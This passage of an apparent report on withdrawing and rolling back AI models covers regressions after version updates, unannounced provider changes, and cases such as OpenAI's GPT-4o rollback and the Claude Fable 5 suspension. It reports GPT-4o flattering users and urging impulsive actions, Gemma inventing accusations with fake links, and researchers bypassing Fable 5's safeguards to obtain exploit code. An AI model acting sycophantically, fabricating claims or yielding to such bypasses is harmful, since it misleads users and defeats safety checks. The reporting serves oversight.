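| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
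| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Even when the average score rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of items got reliably worse. A rollback would reverse the gains and losses. Going back from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 would make 11.3% of the instruction tasks worse and 8.3% better, so customers would notice new faults as well as fixes to old ones. These rates are probably higher than a typical firm would see, because Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

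Much of the drop in performance after switching models can come from formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on instruction following under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when the marking ignored small differences in layout. A program that expects an exact format would fail more often, even though a person reading the answers might not notice any decline.

The same upgrade can help one customer and harm another. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used fixed prompts to have successive models rate how well a text answers a search query. With a short prompt, GPT-4o Mini matched the human rating and GPT-5 Mini did not in 28% of cases. With a longer prompt that split the task into separate questions, GPT-5 Mini was more accurate. Rolling everyone back to GPT-4o Mini would therefore help users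 of the short prompt but harm users of the longer one. When the newer model is clearly better, a rollback introduces more errors than the upgrade did. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of the ratings from right to wrong, and moving back did so for 21.8%.

Firms can't easily predict which answers an update will make worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) covers six updates and finds that no single measure, such as the model's confidence in its answer, predicts this for all tasks. Firms therefore have to test, and doing so properly is laborious. Xu and Wu's method would need 10,000 calls to compare two models on 100 questions, and running each question once would not have reliably established any of the 457 changes they found. In Kim's data, only 4.5% of commit messages mentioned any evaluation or regression tests.

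*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends that firms set a threshold for each type of risk, for example that every answer must be valid JSON (a common data format), and block a new model until it passes. The paper's own trial was small, with 25 prompts typed into Claude's web interface. Code for logging users in stayed stable across versions while the JSON tasks often went wrong, which shows why separate thresholds are useful. Such a check works well for a planned upgrade. After a withdrawal, it can only show that the replacement isn't good enough, because the firm can no longer return to the old model.

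### Changes that providers do not announce

A firm can test before a switch only if it knows the switch is coming. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model providers and seven hosting companies disclose about changes to models already in use. The study did not try to count the changes. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

All nine providers use version numbers or dates in their model names, but only five document a way to pin an exact version, and only two publish a list of which version each alias currently points to. DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat` went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Eight providers keep a public record of changes, mostly about launches and prices, and two of them flag changes that affect safety. No provider gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the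 one in its published safety tests. After a rollback, customers and regulators therefore have to rely on the provider's word that the faulty version is gone.

Hosting companies can also complicate removal by continuing to offer a model after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. If a developer removed a model because of a dangerous fault, a gap like that would leave it in use for months.

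In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in 189 hosted models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the possible first words of its reply. A lasting shift in these probabilities indicates a change, but the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the hosted models. Of these changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. None of the 19 OpenAI models they tracked showed a change. When the team asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

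Another method, which needs only the text of the replies, gave similar results. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The hosting company Together AI had publicly announced one of these changes, which redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Its customers' applications kept running without code edits, but each customer had to find out whether their prompts still worked.

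## What happened when models were withdrawn

The developers in Kim's study usually had at least two months to prepare for a shutdown. Other users have had a few hours' warning or none. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each removed one of their own models because of a fault or a skipped check. The US government, by contrast, ordered the two removals of Claude in 2026, and neither order was a response to harm the model had done.

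### GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. Staff monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday knew that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

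ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a rollback can be both very large and fast. OpenAI took longer to notice the fault than to reverse it. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched anyway. It had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle.

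The rollback probably undid some useful improvements, because restoring the old version presumably removed every change in the update. Some were meant to improve how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI suspects that the combination caused the problem.

Conditions were about as favourable as they could be, because OpenAI ran both the model and the product, and the previous version had been in service only days before. The users were people rather than programs that expect a fixed format. OpenAI's two accounts cover ChatGPT and do not discuss other firms' products, so the 24 hours measure how quickly OpenAI could change its own service and include no time for downstream firms to adapt.

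### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. That Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

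The letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that he still had access at 9:01pm and ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58pm. The script received an error at 9:59pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

Requests for Claude Fable 5 returned the same "not found" error that retired Claude models return, with the message "Claude Fable 5 is not available. Please use Opus 4.8." The message gave developers who read it a replacement model, but Anthropic did not redirect the requests, so only applications with a built-in fallback would have kept working.

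The government's order barred only foreign nationals. This is a restriction on users, the mildest kind of measure in O'Brien and colleagues' framework. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everybody because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. According to *Total Recall*, an analysis by the research and consulting firm Forrester, a narrower cutoff would have required citizenship details for Anthropic's subscribers and for the employees of its business customers. The cloud companies and resellers offering the model would also have had to enforce the rule, which Forrester considers an even bigger challenge.

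Those intermediaries also had to take part in the full suspension. Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access on Bedrock for all users in all regions, according to an Amazon notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The notice is marked 01:26 on 13 June, with no time zone. If that is Universal Time, Amazon posted it at 9:26pm Eastern, about half an hour before Willison lost access. Bedrock kept Claude 3 Haiku for months after its retirement, so the platform can withdraw a model much faster when the request follows a government order.

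The evidence about other intermediaries is weaker. Devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that Vercel, whose gateway passes requests to models from several developers, cut off access too. PulseAugur's *US Government Pulls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Offline*, an entry on a news aggregator, lists the coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor among the affected products. Neither source gives times or user numbers.

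Few products seem to have broken. Forrester notes that many organisations had access to Fable 5 for testing, but most had not yet built it into existing products in any meaningful way, and it doubts that the suspension affected them much. The episode is therefore good evidence that a developer can stop serving a model within hours, but it shows very little about what happens to products that depend on the model. If Anthropic had received the same order a year after launch, many more firms would have had to find a replacement that night.

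The suspension may also have removed little danger. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Opus 4.8, the substitute named in the error message. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, but if the finding is right, customers who switched to Opus 4.8 as advised were using a model with the ability that had prompted the order.

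On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the order. Customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had to wait longer, and Anthropic promised only to restore their access "as quickly as possible".

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic, which trained the classifier, reports that it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, so this time the substitution is automatic. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. A firm that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have had reason to test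 it again in July.

Anthropic says some of the confusion arose because there is no agreed way to judge how serious such a bypass is. It has started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four criteria: how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily someone could find the technique. A low score could justify adding a new filter instead of suspending the model, though governments would not have to follow the scale.

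### Claude at the Pentagon, March to October 2026

The Pentagon had used Claude for much longer. Claude had become the first frontier model on classified US government networks, through the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud service, and until early 2026 it was the only one authorised there. The Pentagon then demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

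On 27 February President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. A formal notice on 5 March declared the company a supply-chain risk "effective immediately" (Fortune, 2026). Emil Michael, the official who had led the negotiations, said the leadership was alarmed at being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative" (Fortune, 2026).

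A source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that installing another model was the easy part. The article identifies three slower jobs: reworking the software around the model, getting security approval and retraining the people who use it. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official quoted there, worried particularly about the retraining. Experienced users had learned where Claude tended to go wrong, and they might keep checking for its mistakes while the new model made different ones.

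In March, a Reuters investigation carried by Air Force Times reported that Palantir's Maven Smart System relied on prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The military uses Maven to analyse intelligence and target weapons. According to one source, Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven as well as replace the model. Other staff stood to lose agents they had created to search large amounts of data, and some were already doing such searches by hand in Microsoft Excel.

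Certifying a replacement system looked likely to be the slowest step. Joe Saunders, the head of a security contractor, told Reuters that it could take 12 to 18 months, well beyond the six-month deadline. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic tools in use for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

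Some people also delayed on purpose. Reuters found Pentagon staff "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. Such delays are less likely when a model is dangerous. Here, many users saw no fault in Claude and thought it was better than the alternatives.

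Smaller firms stopped sooner. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that an investor told CNBC that ten defence start-ups in its portfolio had backed away from using Claude for defence work within days. They did so before they had found replacements. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the meantime, even during the conflict with Iran.

*The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in early June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". He said Maven's users preferred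 newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

The BBC described a less smooth withdrawal. It reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a Korean summary, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The Pentagon had originally aimed to stop by the end of August but missed that target because Claude was built into several systems. The summary puts the delay at about two months, though the dates suggest closer to five weeks. It lists Maven among the systems that had contained Claude but doesn't say when Maven switched, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Michael on that point.

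The 90% figure is a spoken estimate from Michael, an official with a stake in the outcome, who did not explain whether it counted systems, users or the volume of work. Even so, the Pentagon seems to have finished in about seven months, far sooner than Saunders's estimate implied. It may have sped up its approvals or treated a new model inside Maven as a smaller change than a new system.

Claude remained on sale to almost everyone else. One official told Vincent about paying for Claude at home and doing in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of the Pentagon's own platform, which had no API access and did not let users build agents. The removal might not be permanent. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in the summer, but an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in September. In October, 17 former national security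 officials asked the appeals court to rehear the case.

### Gemma and WizardLM-2

Hosted models become unavailable when enough companies switch them off. Gemma and WizardLM-2 are open-weight models, and Google and Microsoft removed much less than the headlines suggested.

In autumn 2025 US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that its Gemma model had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her and supported them with links that led to error pages or unrelated news stories. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models and building applications. Google said that people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, and that it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool (TechCrunch report reprinted in Blackburn, 2025, *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*).

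Google kept Gemma available through its API, and downloaded copies kept working. A retailer whose chatbot used the API would have noticed no change, and its customers could presumably still have received the same false answers. The withdrawal was a reasonable measure against casual public use because it removed the easiest way to put questions to Gemma, but it did not fix the fault in the model.

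Microsoft tried to withdraw WizardLM-2 completely. Its researchers in Beijing published the model on 15 April 2024 and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. The next day, the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, in a post reproduced by Android Authority. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), which summarises a report by The Information.

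By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. One of these copies was still online in July 2026, more than two years after Microsoft deleted the model, and its Hugging Face page, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the preceding month. The page lists an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to redistribute the model, so Microsoft probably had little legal basis to demand that the copies be removed. Hugging Face also hosts a version that another user compressed for machines with 48 gigabytes of graphics memory.

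Other companies hosted WizardLM-2, so customers could use it without downloading it. OctoAI, a hosting company, kept offering it after the withdrawal under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", which a search for "WizardLM" would have missed. Featherless' *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024) also lists the re-uploaded copy. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, the model was available until 18 November 2026, two years and seven months after Microsoft deleted it, according to OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B*. OpenRouter doesn't say why it became unavailable, but customers had probably moved on to newer models.

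OctoAI also arranged the missing toxicity test, which the evaluation company Vijil ran. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33, where higher is better, compared with 89.46 for Mixtral-8x22B, the freely available model from which Microsoft had made it. On 50 prompts designed to provoke toxic answers, WizardLM-2 did slightly worse, passing 96% to Mixtral's 100%. OctoAI was selling access to the model and so wanted a good result. Still, the copies seem to have done little harm in this respect, but that was luck, because Microsoft could not have recalled them if the test had gone badly.

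### Speed, scope and completeness

| Removal | Time taken | Who lost access | Replacement | What remained available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About 24 hours, after a weekend of monitoring | ChatGPT users | The previous version | Not covered in OpenAI's accounts |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours 38 minutes for Willison | All customers, until 1 July at the earliest | Opus 4.8, if the customer switched | Other Claude models |
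| Claude at the Pentagon | About 7 months | The Pentagon and its contractors | Models including ChatGPT and Grok | Claude for most other customers |
| Gemma | Not given | AI Studio users | None named | The API and downloaded copies |
| WizardLM-2 | Hours | People using Microsoft's own download pages | None | Re-uploaded copies and hosted services |

These times cover different work. OpenAI and Anthropic changed what their own services delivered, while the Pentagon also had to choose new models, approve them and rebuild what its staff had made with Claude. Some of Anthropic's customers may have faced similar work after 12 June, but Willison's script recorded only when the model stopped responding.

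Replacing a model is also easier when only one customer is leaving. That customer can switch at its own pace while keeping the old model running, and it doesn't compete with the supplier's other customers for a replacement. The Pentagon's seven months therefore can't be used as an estimate for a general withdrawal, which would leave customers less time to switch and test.

The suspension of Fable 5 was the most complete removal, because Anthropic and its partners controlled the servers that ran it. Microsoft also deleted WizardLM-2, but anyone could still get it the next day.
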